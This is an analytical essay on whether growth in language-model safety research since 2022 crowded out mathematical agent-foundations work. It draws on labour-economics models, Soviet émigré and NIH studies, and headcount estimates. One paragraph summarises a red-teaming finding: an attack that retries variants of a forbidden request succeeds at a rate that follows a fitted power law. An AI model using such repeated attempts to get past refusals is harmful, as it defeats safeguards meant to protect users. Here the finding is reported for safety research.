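# Whether machine-learning engineers and mathematical alignment theorists draw on the same talent pool

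## The two kinds of research and what it would take for one to draw people from the other

Technical AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Researchers take two very different approaches. Some use mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, decide and hold goals, mostly without working with current AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out and promoted this programme, which is called agent foundations. Other researchers run experiments on the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, studying how the models behave, how training shapes them and what goes on inside them, in order to make them safe. This work can be called language-model safety.

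Since 2022 most newcomers have gone into language-model safety, and agent foundations has stayed very small. Some people in the field think agent foundations has stayed small because language-model safety grew. They can be right only if the two share a talent pool, meaning that a meaningful number of people could have done either kind of work well and would have accepted either on realistic terms.

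### What the work is like

A typical problem in agent foundations is to find the mathematical object behind an intuitive notion. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes the field as the theory of how intelligent agents should make decisions, and lists embedded agency among its topics. Textbook decision theory treats the decision-maker as outside the world, like a gambler who works out the expected value of each bet on a list and picks one. But a program that acts in the world is also part of it, so it cannot hold a complete model of the world. Its surroundings may also include copies of it, or other programs that predict what it will do. The problem is to define mathematically what "choosing the best action" means for such a program.

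A finished result is a definition with a theorem about it. One example, which predates agent foundations, is the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970. It concerns a device that controls a system by responding to the system's state, where the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, and they called this function from states to responses a model of the system. People usually mean much more than this by a model of the world, and theorists have since looked for conditions under which an agent must contain a richer one.

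Work on such a theorem needs almost no equipment. Alex Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, describes it in *Agent foundations* (2025) as reading mathematics books, pacing about, and trying to state theorems and then prove them. Altair has never felt the need for an experiment. In an interview for *What is it like doing AI safety work*, John Wentworth, another theorist, described spending whole days with a notebook or whiteboard, stuck on one problem. A colleague listens and asks for examples, and Wentworth estimates that this has multiplied output on theory by two to five times.

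Research on agent foundations produces results slowly. Altair paid a handful of fellows to work on it for three months, and they spent most of that time getting up to speed. In the *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair counts two posts with small original results and no papers, and reports no result from three years of personal research. Altair thinks comparable short programmes produce papers mostly when the project centres on an experiment.

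Language-model safety researchers study models that already exist and respond to questions in seconds. Ethan Perez, who does this kind of research, lists several typical areas in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. One is whether a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Another is the study of "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can examine the misbehaviour. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes work that looks for hidden goals using probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and steering, which alters that activity to change the model's behaviour.

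The two kinds of research also differ in rhythm. Perez recommends running an experiment overnight, looking at the results in the morning, deciding what to try next, then writing the code and starting the next run before going home. An experiment that takes longer than about sixteen hours breaks this loop and is almost never worth it. Perez told the same interviewers that a project takes about a month of reading and discussion, one to six months of implementation, and a month of final experiments and writing. When judging collaborators, Perez gives implementation speed 45 per cent of the weight. In *How I think about my research process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, similarly advises running many experiments and repeatedly asking how much information they yield per unit of time.

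The finished result here is usually a measured regularity. Perez and colleagues studied an attack that tries many variants of a forbidden request until the model complies with one. If $A$ is the attack's success rate and $N$ the number of attempts, they found roughly

$$-\log A = c\,N^{-b},$$

with $b$ and $c$ fitted to the data. This shows up as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line allows a forecast for an attacker who can afford many more attempts. Perez notes that the pattern stayed invisible until they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate in place of the rate itself.

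A few people have done both kinds of research. Alex Turner, who specialised in theory before turning to experiments, told the interviewers that an experimental day was roughly six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. A theory day was roughly an even mixture of reading, writing and thinking. The interviews date from around 2022, so the coding hours in particular may be different now.

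### The work in between

Much research fits neither description. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a learner can infer from a given amount of data and computation. Neural network theorists try to explain why training produces the networks it does. Mathematical interpretability describes the computations inside a trained network in exact terms. All three fields need serious mathematics and bear on systems that people build.

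The style of neural network theory has also been changing, which affects who can do it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses "learning mechanics" to mean a physics-like science of training, and predicts that it will develop in partnership with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that many earlier theorists of machine learning came from computer science and prized formal proof. The newer work accepts models that fall short of a mathematician's rigour so long as they explain measurements. This would suit a physicist but might not suit a pure mathematician, and a strong engineer who likes simple models could get further in it than in agent foundations. *Quick paper review* relays the analogy that learning mechanics resembles physics, interpretability resembles biology, and tests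 of a model's behaviour resemble psychology. If that is right, research varies gradually from theory to experiment, and people work at every point in between.

Researchers divide the two kinds of research differently. Perez's advice on experimental work explicitly excludes interpretability. Wentworth, replying to comments on a 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, says he does not usually count interpretability as part of prosaic alignment, which studies today's methods directly because it expects dangerous AI to come from roughly those methods. Yet much interpretability work consists of experiments on current language models, so a simple count would group it with language-model safety. A physicist who takes up the mathematics of neural networks would therefore count as a gain for theory under one classification and a loss under another.

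### Two accounts of the same growth

On one account, language-model safety absorbed people who would otherwise have done theory because it offered better terms. Ngo (2026) writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that groups strongly sceptical of agent foundations have most of the money and jobs in AI safety, and Wentworth argues that newcomers get sorted away from hard theoretical problems towards easier ones with visible output. Some people clearly could have done either kind of research. Paul Christiano wrote several papers in agent foundations before helping to develop the training of language models from human feedback, as Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* (2026). Under Wentworth's essay, a doctoral student in physics asked how to start in alignment and offered to be an underpaid assistant to somebody with large theoretical ambitions. The student's only lead was MATS,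 a programme that places newcomers with research mentors, and the student feared it would lead to the work Wentworth was criticising.

The opposing view is that language-model safety brought in people who would never have done theory. On this view, it gave software engineers who like building things and seeing them run a new way to work on AI safety, when they would otherwise be at software companies. Some advocates of theory also hold this view, for a practical reason. If most people suited to mathematical work are not suited to training neural networks, then paying for more theory draws few people away from language-model safety.

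Both accounts fit the same head count, with one field large and growing and the other small. They differ over what the entrants would have done otherwise, which a head count doesn't measure. A third possibility comes from a commenter who had once received support from MIRI, who suggested that agent foundations suffered when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", since many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. Theorists who left for that reason might have left even if language-model safety had never grown.

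Crowding out occurs when the growth of one kind of research causes a loss to another, not when one just happens to grow as the other declines. It requires some degree of substitutability, which is how readily one person could do, and would choose, either kind of work. Money and prestige can shift from one field to the other even if no researchers move.

### Who moves when the terms improve

Economists' standard model for choices like this goes back to A. D. Roy, who asked in 1951 whether, in a society of hunters and fishermen, the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. The answer depends on how each skill is spread through the population, whether people good at one are also good at the other, and how well each trade rewards skill.

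Applied here, the model gives each person an ability $a_T$ in theory and an ability $a_L$ in language-model safety. The value of a job in either field is the sum of its pay $p$, its standing $s$ and the person's enjoyment $e$ of the work, all in common units:

$$V_T = p_T(a_T) + s_T(a_T) + e_T, \qquad V_L = p_L(a_L) + s_L(a_L) + e_L.$$

Ability matters because pay and standing depend on it. Someone very weak at proofs will get a poor offer from a theory group, or none. A third value, $V_O$, is that of the best job outside both fields. Each person takes the option with the highest of the three values.

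Now let language-model jobs improve by an amount $\Delta$, and let $c$ be the cost of switching, for instance a year of retraining. A theorist leaves for language-model safety when $V_L + \Delta - c$ exceeds $V_T$. Since theory was the better choice before the improvement, the people who move are those for whom

$$0 \le V_T - V_L < \Delta - c.$$

So one kind of research can draw people from the other only if they were already close to indifferent between the two. People who love one kind of work and dislike the other are not in this group, even if they are very good at both.

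In a hypothetical example, three newcomers would lose nothing by switching fields. Mira is able in both machine learning and theory, Tom only in machine learning, and Jun only in theory. Language-model jobs improve by four points.

| | Theory | Language-model safety before | Language-model safety after | Best job elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 8 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Tom | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Jun | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

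Before the improvement, Mira and Jun do theory and Tom works outside both fields. Afterwards, Mira and Tom work in language-model safety, and Jun still does theory. Language-model safety has gained two people, one of them from theory.

The diversion ratio puts a number on this: of the people who entered language-model safety, it is the share who would otherwise have done alignment theory. Here it is one half. The idea comes from the study of competing products, where economists measure it in more than one way. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) reports on an experiment in which people chose a book and then made a second choice. The diversion ratio from book $j$ to book $k$ is the number who chose $j$ first and $k$ second, divided by everybody who chose $j$ first. The same ratio follows from the shares alone. Write $s_L$ and $s_T$ for the shares of people now in language-model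 safety and in theory, and $s_T^{(L)}$ for the share who would do theory if language-model safety did not exist. Then

$$D_{L \to T} = \frac{s_T^{(L)} - s_T}{s_L} = \frac{2/3 - 1/3}{2/3} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Every term except $s_T^{(L)}$ can in principle be counted. The whole dispute is about $s_T^{(L)}$, which describes what would have happened in different circumstances.

*Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) instead defines the ratio using a very small price rise, as the share of buyers leaving one product who switch to the other. The two measures can differ. Suppose that language-model jobs had improved by only two and a half points. Mira would have moved, since 8.5 is more than 8, but Tom would have stayed away, since 6.5 is less than 7. The ratio for that smaller improvement is one. People who are close to switching fields may be quite unlike the typical member of a field,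 so a study of recent movers cannot simply substitute for a study of everyone who entered.

A ratio based on responses to price or convenience can also be negative. *Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data* (2023), a study of travel by car, transit and on-demand vehicles, treats a negative ratio as a sign that two options are complements, as when people who drive less also take fewer trains. Similarly, the growth of language-model safety could have brought people into theory by making AI safety better known. A ratio based on second choices cannot show this because it is a share of people, which cannot be negative.

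The size of the two fields matters as much as the ratio. If the example had forty-nine people like Tom, and still one Mira and one Jun, fifty people would enter language-model safety, one of them from theory. The diversion ratio would drop to 2 per cent, but theory would still lose one of its two members. In general, the number of people lost is the ratio multiplied by the number of entrants. With a thousand entrants, a ratio of 2 per cent means twenty people lost, which would hardly affect a field of five thousand but would remove 40 per cent of a field of fifty.

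Even then, losing a person does not always leave a theory post empty. If theory groups have more good applicants than they can fund, another applicant takes Mira's place, and theory loses only the difference in quality between the two. Altair received fourteen applications for the Dovetail fellowship, accepted three and wished for more funding. Several of the eleven rejected applicants were unsuitable, though, so fewer than eleven were realistic replacements.

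How the in-between work is classified can change the diversion ratio a lot. Suppose a hundred people enter language-model safety, ten of them in mathematical interpretability, and that all ten would otherwise have done agent foundations, as would two of the other ninety. If mathematical interpretability counts as language-model safety, the ratio is twelve in a hundred. If it counts as theory, those ten people have only moved within theory, and the ratio is two in ninety, a little over 2 per cent. Anyone estimating the ratio should therefore state how they classify this group.

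### Ability, direction and career stage

Evidence that people could do both kinds of work does little to show whether they would. If Mira's best outside job, perhaps in a physics department, were rated 9 instead of 5, she would still enter language-model work when those jobs improved to 10. But she would otherwise have done physics, so she would add nothing to the diversion from theory, even though she is as able in theory as before. Altair's applicants also differed in their willingness to do theory. They fell into two fairly distinct groups, people already committed to agent foundations and people applying to anything loosely related to AI. Altair turned down applicants who were clearly not there for agent foundations. Fourteen applications are far too few to generalise from, but they show that applying to a theory programme is weak evidence of wanting to do theory.

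Willingness to do theory also depends on the terms offered. Dovetail paid its fellows $25 an hour, and someone who would refuse theory on those terms might accept it at twice the pay with a three-year contract. A claim about what people "would have done" therefore means little unless the terms are specified. Two reasonable choices are present terms and the terms theory would have had if funders had never turned to language models. The second would probably give a higher diversion ratio.

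It may also be much easier for a mathematician to become an experimenter than for an engineer to become a theorist. Perez thinks that most people can become good or very good at the skills of experimental work with six to eighteen months of trying, and that practice matters more than talent for many of them. Wentworth thinks people need "years of technical study" before they can make headway on the hard theoretical problems, and *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* likewise describes strong conceptual thinkers as slower to develop than people who run experiments. Some of Wentworth's readers doubt that the bar is as high as he sets it, and each of these writers is judging the difficulty of their own kind of work.

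For theory to be crowded out, it is enough that people with advanced mathematical training can and do take up experiments, which is the easy direction. Whether engineers could ever prove theorems about agents affects the size of the diversion ratio, because engineers make up part of the denominator. The rates of crossing in the two directions can differ greatly, even in the small example. With forty-nine Toms, 2 per cent of those in language-model safety would otherwise do theory. Yet if theory had closed down before the terms changed, Mira would have gone to language-model safety and Jun would have left the field, so half of the theorists would have crossed over. A high rate of crossing among former theorists therefore doesn't show what most language-model researchers would otherwise have done.

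Switching between the two kinds of research gets harder as a career progresses. Two undergraduates with the same courses in probability and linear algebra may be interchangeable. Five years later, one knows how to get a difficult training run to work, the other knows a particular body of theorems, and each would be a beginner in the other's job. Mira's preference for theory over language-model safety was worth two points and the improvement was worth four, so she moves if the difficulty of switching counts for less than two. She moves as a student, but if the difficulty later rises to three she stays in theory, even though her tastes have not changed. Turner and Christiano moved after substantial theoretical work, so the difficulty does not stop everyone. But established theorists could stay in theory year after year while most of the students who might have joined them went into language-model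 safety instead.

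## How readily scientists in other fields change what they work on

Economists have measured how hard it is for scientists to change subject, and whether newcomers change more easily than established researchers. The best evidence on mathematicians comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. For decades the Soviet authorities had restricted letters, travel and publication abroad, and Soviet mathematics had developed its own specialities. In the late 1980s differential equations accounted for almost 18 per cent of Soviet papers and only about 5 per cent of American ones. When the borders opened, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They were far more productive than the average American mathematician, and they mostly kept to their old subjects. Some Americans therefore suddenly faced strong competition, while others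 were hardly affected. No American had chosen a speciality in the 1970s in anticipation of these arrivals, so they work much like an experiment.

### When newcomers want the same posts

George Borjas and Kirk Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared 29,392 American mathematicians before and after the arrival of 336 Soviet émigrés. They scored each American by how closely the person's earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern across 63 fields. One version of the score is a correlation, where 0 means no relation to the Soviet pattern and 1 a perfect match. They then estimated

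$$y_{it} = \phi_i + \phi_t + X_{it}\gamma + \theta\,(T_t \times \text{Index}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of papers mathematician $i$ published in year $t$. The first two terms control for fixed differences between mathematicians and for anything that affected all of them that year, and $X_{it}$ controls for experience. $T_t$ equals 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient $\theta$ measures how much worse mathematicians with Soviet-like interests did from 1992 onwards, compared with other mathematicians.

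The estimate was −0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over seventeen years. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers that the average American mathematician published in the period. But the estimate compares no overlap with perfect overlap, and most real differences are smaller. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.63, and someone at 0.6 would have lost about a fifth of average output.

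Having research interests that perfectly matched those of Soviet researchers raised the chance of giving up publishing in any given year by roughly half, mainly for people less than ten years into their careers. It also raised the chance of moving to another institution by 17 percentage points. Publication records cannot show whether the people who stopped publishing had no more good work to publish or could no longer find places to publish it.

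The émigrés were excellent mathematicians and brought valuable ideas, but the number of posts hardly changed. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Arthur Jaffe, then chair of Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the émigrés, and all refused. In 1991 unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 per cent. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote, so the country's total mathematical output grew little.

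Language-model safety could not crowd out theory in quite this way, because its researchers do not apply for posts in agent foundations. It would have to draw away theorists or the money that pays them. The Soviet case is more relevant as evidence that a country can easily have more first-rate mathematicians than it is willing to employ.

### Whether the mathematicians changed subject

The same arrival shows how far mathematicians will move to escape competition. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) labelled the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". They classified each American by the field of their first paper, which probably came from the doctoral thesis in most cases, and then tracked the fields of their later papers.

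In the 1980s, mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the share was about half. Those who had started in American-style fields wrote about a fifth of their later papers in Soviet-style fields, and that share hardly changed. Mathematicians were therefore moving away from the new competitors rather than towards the new ideas. After adjusting for experience and differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate the shift at about 12 percentage points.

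Competition inside the United States cannot explain all of this, because mathematicians elsewhere also shifted, by 9.4 points. The American shift was 3.1 points larger. Weighted by output, the émigrés had added 3.4 per cent to the supply of mathematicians in the United States and 2.0 per cent elsewhere. If that difference of 1.4 per cent produced the extra 3.1 points, each 1 per cent of supply produced 2.2 points, and the full 3.4 per cent would have produced about 7.5. That leaves a sizeable part of the 12 points to something other than the émigrés. The calculation assumes that newly accessible Soviet ideas affected every country equally.

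Mathematicians usually went about a year between papers, but for those who had started in Soviet-style fields, the gap before a first American-style paper averaged 2.3 years before 1992 and 5.1 years afterwards. People moving in the opposite direction also took longer after 1992, 3.4 years instead of 2.2, and with statistical controls the extra delay for those leaving Soviet-style fields shrinks to about a year, so the 5.1-year average is not a good estimate of the time needed to retrain. The direction of cause is also unclear. Some mathematicians may have published nothing for years because they were learning a new field, and others may have tried a new field because they could no longer publish in the old one.

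The most prolific mathematicians stayed in their fields, and the émigrés' effect on first moves into a new field vanished for people publishing about three and a half papers a year, the top 1 per cent. Difficulty in moving does not explain this, since they had shorter delays than other people when they changed field. Borjas and Doran infer that the best mathematicians gained enough from having the émigrés nearby to offset the competition. People who probably had tenure were also somewhat less likely to try a new field.

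Newcomers to the profession, who had no old speciality to abandon, also adjusted. The share of American mathematicians' first papers that were in Soviet-style fields fell from 32.7 per cent in 1989 to about 22 per cent by 2007. After 1992, the American share fell on average by 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest of the world.

These moves were all within mathematics. Most mathematical fields are very far apart, measured by how rarely their papers cite each other, so the moves were not trivial. Still, a professor could go from differential equations to statistics without changing jobs. The mathematicians who joined AI companies in 2026 changed employer as well as subject, and many theorists who take up experiments must also learn to write and debug training code. The records end in 2009, before language models could help people write and debug code.

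### How much money it takes

In the Soviet case, competition pushed researchers out of a subject, whereas language-model safety would have to attract them with better pay, funding or standing. The closest measurement of how researchers respond to such incentives comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research through two main channels. Scientists can propose almost any project, or answer a request for applications, which sets money aside for a stated topic. Applications for money on unfamiliar topics give some evidence of what it takes to get scientists to change direction.

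Myers scored how similar each request was to each scientist's earlier work and estimated the chance that the scientist would apply:

$$\Pr(\text{apply}) = \alpha + \sigma S + \phi P + \delta \tilde n,$$

where $S$ is the similarity, $P$ the amount of money on offer and $\tilde n$ the number of rivals the scientist would expect. The ratio $\sigma/\phi$ gives the extra money needed to make up for one unit less similarity. The term for rivals matters because a large fund attracts many applicants, which puts others off. Without that term, scientists would seem to care less about money than they do.

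Similarity mattered much more than money. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so a 10 per cent rise in expected funding changes similarity by only about 1 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to an abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that a small change takes a substantial amount.

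The million-dollar estimate is a poor guide to what it would take to move a theorist. NIH grants pay for laboratories, and a biologist who changes topic may need different equipment, staff and collaborators, whereas a theorist needs far less. Grant money is also not personal income, while a job at an AI company raises the researcher's own pay. The scientists who apply for these grants already have research programmes to redirect, so the estimate is weak evidence about students. Scientists who won the targeted grants stayed with their new direction, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in making the switch, and this probably applies to theorists too.

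Better terms can also affect people with secure jobs differently from people without them. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a nationally representative sample of American academics. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not the other academics. If that holds outside universities, a three-year contract in agent foundations might do little to reassure a recent graduate who expects to be looking for work when it ends.

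### What happens to the work of people who move

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work, and found that impact fell steeply as the departure grew. People whose earlier research was failing may be more likely to switch, which would produce the same pattern even if switching did no harm. But the penalty also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, many of whom had reasons to switch that were unrelated to how their earlier research was going.

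The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data and the breadth of the method. But the reviewer cautioned that the rewards of a move may arrive late and that journals' preferences may have changed over time. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields, since the two may not match.

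Impact is an awkward measure for comparing moves between alignment theory and language-model safety. Agent foundations has very few readers, so a theorist who moves into experiments gains a far larger audience and could attract more citations than before, even with papers that are mediocre by the new field's standards. A researcher moving the other way would lose readers even if the work were excellent. The prospect of losing impact would make researchers hesitate to leave a field where they are doing well, but the size of that loss doesn't measure how good their work in the new field would be.

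Most researchers who change direction seem to avoid the problem by moving a little at a time. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes a study of scientists' careers in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which found that few scientists leave their original focus, and that those who do move gradually and tend to include earlier favourite topics among their new interests. A mathematician following this pattern would be more likely to drift into learning theory or mathematical interpretability than to start running behavioural tests on chatbots. If researchers leave agent foundations, many may therefore end up working between the two fields.

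### How many people have the mathematics

These studies all concern people already working in a field. Separately, the supply of people with the right training is very large. In the records that Borjas and Doran used, 44,366 American mathematicians published for the first time between 1992 and 2009, or about 2,500 a year. American universities now award about two thousand doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, a similar number in physics and somewhat more in computer science. That is at least six thousand new doctorates a year, while only a few dozen people worldwide have ever worked full-time on agent foundations.

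If theory groups wanted to hire ten people a year, they would need one in every six hundred of these graduates. A doctorate does not show that someone can find the right definition for a vague idea, which is the skill theorists say they need most. But even if only one graduate in fifty has that skill, that leaves 120 people a year, more than the whole field has ever employed. Mathematical ability is therefore not scarce at this scale, so any shortage must have another cause.

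Few of the people able to do the work may want to do it. If one in fifty of those 120 knows about agent foundations, thinks AI is dangerous and would enjoy the problems, there would be two or three potential recruits a year. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but it shows how a field can be short of recruits even when many people could do its work. Language-model safety could draw some of that small group away from agent foundations, because it also recruits mathematically able people who already worry about AI.

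The number of paid posts could be the limit instead, in which case theory groups could replace most of the people they lose. The Soviet émigrés are the clearest example of this limit, since nobody doubted that they could do mathematics. More funding would quickly relieve a shortage of posts, but it would do much less about a shortage of interest unless better pay and longer contracts persuaded people to look at the problems.

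Whether someone suits the problems is harder to observe. An algebraist may be brilliant at questions that somebody else has made precise but dislike spending months deciding what to ask. Such a person would count as available in any table of doctorates but would be unlikely to last in agent foundations. The 2012 and 2015 studies do not measure this, because everyone in them moved between fields that already had settled definitions and standards of proof.

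### A young field that people join from conviction

Agent foundations differs from the fields in these studies partly because nearly everyone in it came from another field. They have already gone through the difficulty of changing subject once, often for less money and prestige than they could have had. There are two opposite guesses about what this implies.

Conviction might keep theorists in their field. Scott Stern's 2004 study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, which Myers covers in the same lectures, tested whether researchers accept lower pay for jobs that let them do science. Abler people tend to get both more money and more freedom, so Stern compared different offers made to the same person. He found that the jobs with more science paid less. People who value theory in this way will turn down a moderately better-paid offer from a language-model group. Theory groups can also recruit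 them for less money, so low pay in agent foundations does not by itself show that its members are close to leaving.

But many alignment theorists do mathematics because they want to prevent a disaster. Someone who took up agent foundations for that reason could leave it quickly, even without a rise in salary, if they came to believe that experiments would help more or that there was no longer time for theory to produce results. A biologist who likes a particular protein has no comparable reason to drop it overnight. The studies of pay and grants therefore probably understate how readily such theorists would move, though they probably overstate it for those who think that only theory can solve the problem.

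Because alignment theory is a young field, the evidence on newcomers is more relevant than the evidence on professors. Most people who might have become alignment theorists since 2022 had no established research programme to give up, so they don't much resemble the NIH biologists or the mathematicians with ten years' experience. They most closely resemble the American students who chose thesis topics after 1992. Those students did respond to changed prospects, but over fifteen years, and most of them had never been likely to choose a Soviet-style field.

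## How many people entered after 2022, and from what backgrounds

How many recruits theory could have lost depends on how many people entered AI safety after 2022 and on their backgrounds. Stephen McAleese, who has made the fullest count of the field, estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time researchers as one. When McAleese repeated the estimate in 2025, the figure was 620.

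### Who works on what

McAleese searched for technical AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work before guessing how many full-time staff it had. The 2025 list has 70 entries, including three organisations that have closed. Each organisation gets a single category, and the active ones divide like this:

| Category | FTEs at active organisations |
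|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of models | 100 |
| Language-model safety, narrowly defined | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Theoretical AI safety | 4 |
| Six smaller categories | 16 |

These rows add up to 624, four more than McAleese's total. McAleese describes the miscellaneous group as mostly experimental work that is not purely about language models. It also contains 48 FTEs at MATS and two shared office projects, where some staff presumably support researchers but do no research themselves.

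Of the eight people in agent foundations, five work at Dovetail, two at CORAL, which develops a learning theory of agents, and one at Orthogonal. MIRI's ten are no longer counted because McAleese marks the group as closed in 2024. The four people under theoretical AI safety all work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They are alignment theorists because they try to put explanations of what neural networks do into exact mathematical form, though they don't work on agent foundations. Even with ARC included, theorists are about 2 per cent of the field.

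A list of organisations will miss theorists who work alone. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is organised by research topic instead, and names eight people under agent foundations without estimating FTEs. It gives estimates for three neighbouring topics: 1 to 10 FTEs on how an agent could modify itself and keep its goals, 1 to 10 on how different minds arrive at the same concepts, and 3 on the learning theory of agents. These estimates shouldn't be added together because some people appear under several topics. Counting each name once gives 15 people across the four topics, including John Wentworth, who has no entry in McAleese's list. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic and did not try to name everybody, and some of the 15 may work part-time, but eight is probably still too low.

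McAleese's figure of 5 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for Dovetail may be too high. Alex Altair, commenting on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), put the group at an average of 2 FTEs over that year. Agent foundations is so small that the way one group's part-timers are counted can change the field's estimated size by a third.

### How much the field grew

McAleese's estimates rose from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 620 in 2025, an increase of about 320, but McAleese made the two estimates in different ways. The 2022 figure included about 80 people under "Other", whom McAleese found by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The 2025 list has no such group and only a couple of entries for individuals. Without those 80 people, the 2022 figure would be about 220 and the growth about 400.

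The 2025 list also gives the year each organisation started, so growth can be calculated with a single method. Organisations that started in 2023 or later have 243 FTEs, and the three that closed had 25, so net growth is 218. This is almost certainly too low, because McAleese uses one staff figure per organisation for every year. Anthropic, for example, is listed with 40 safety researchers in every year from 2021, so none of its hiring since then counts as growth. This method also gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened, and McAleese agrees that the early figures are too high.

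The field probably grew by between 220 and 400 FTEs at the organisations McAleese knew about, and 320 is a reasonable middle figure. Of the 243 FTEs at the newer organisations, 165 work on interpretability or evaluations and one works on agent foundations.

Some of the list's other faults are minor. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs and then 40, which McAleese has accepted is a mistake, and another version of the post gives 604 active FTEs instead of 620. More seriously, the list covers only staff at organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out academics who do similar work in ordinary computer science departments. It also seems to undercount some of the organisations it includes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated its technical staff at 18, where the list has 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 people on safety.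 A third reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and worked out that the true current total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or about 930 to 1,240 FTEs.

The total also depends on what counts as safety work at the AI companies. The 2025 *Shallow Review* lists more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", under iterative alignment, its term for repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training. Most of them are on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. McAleese counted only company teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, which excluded nearly all of these people.

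There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. One estimate from that spring is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships during the year, which would be several times the growth of the previous three years combined. Not all of them will necessarily find jobs in the field. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, while at AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short-lived project teams, only 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become researchers. Depending on which programme is more typical, the fellows of 2026 could add a hundred people to the field or well over a thousand.

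### How a small share of entrants can be half of a small field

McAleese's list puts agent foundations at 17 FTEs in 2022, or 21 including ARC. Even if all 21 had moved to language-model safety, they would have made up less than 7 per cent of the 320 FTEs the field gained. Almost all of the growth must therefore have come from people who were not alignment theorists.

Theory could still have lost most of its potential recruits, because counts of theorists leave out people who never became theorists. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of the 320 entrants to language-model safety, or 8 people, would otherwise have worked in agent foundations. The 2025 count found 8 people active in that field, so it would have had 16 and lost half of its potential members. The other 312 entrants would still have been additional, in the sense that they would never have worked in agent foundations.

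More generally, let $N$ be the number of entrants, $D$ the diversion ratio and $T$ the number of people now in theory. Then the share of would-be theorists who went into language-model safety instead is

$$\frac{DN}{DN + T}.$$

This share reaches one half when $D = T/N$, which here is $8/320$. The table shows what other ratios would mean for the same 320 entrants and 8 theorists.

| Diversion ratio | Recruits lost to theory | Size of theory without the loss | Share lost |
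|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 9.6 | 17% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 11.2 | 29% |
| 2.5% | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| 5% | 16 | 24 | 67% |
| 10% | 32 | 40 | 80% |

A diversion ratio in the low single figures is enough to halve agent foundations, whichever count is used. The ratio needed is 3.7 per cent if the field grew by only 218, and 2 per cent if it grew by 400. Using the *Shallow Review*'s 15 names instead of 8 FTEs raises the ratio to 4.7 per cent. Including the product teams at the AI companies lowers it to about 1 per cent, provided most of those people joined after 2022. Hardly anybody working on language-model safety would notice so few people.

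The calculation counts all 320 as entrants to language-model safety, although a few work on other things, and it leaves out people who left the field and had to be replaced. It also assumes that theory groups could have afforded to employ 8 more people.

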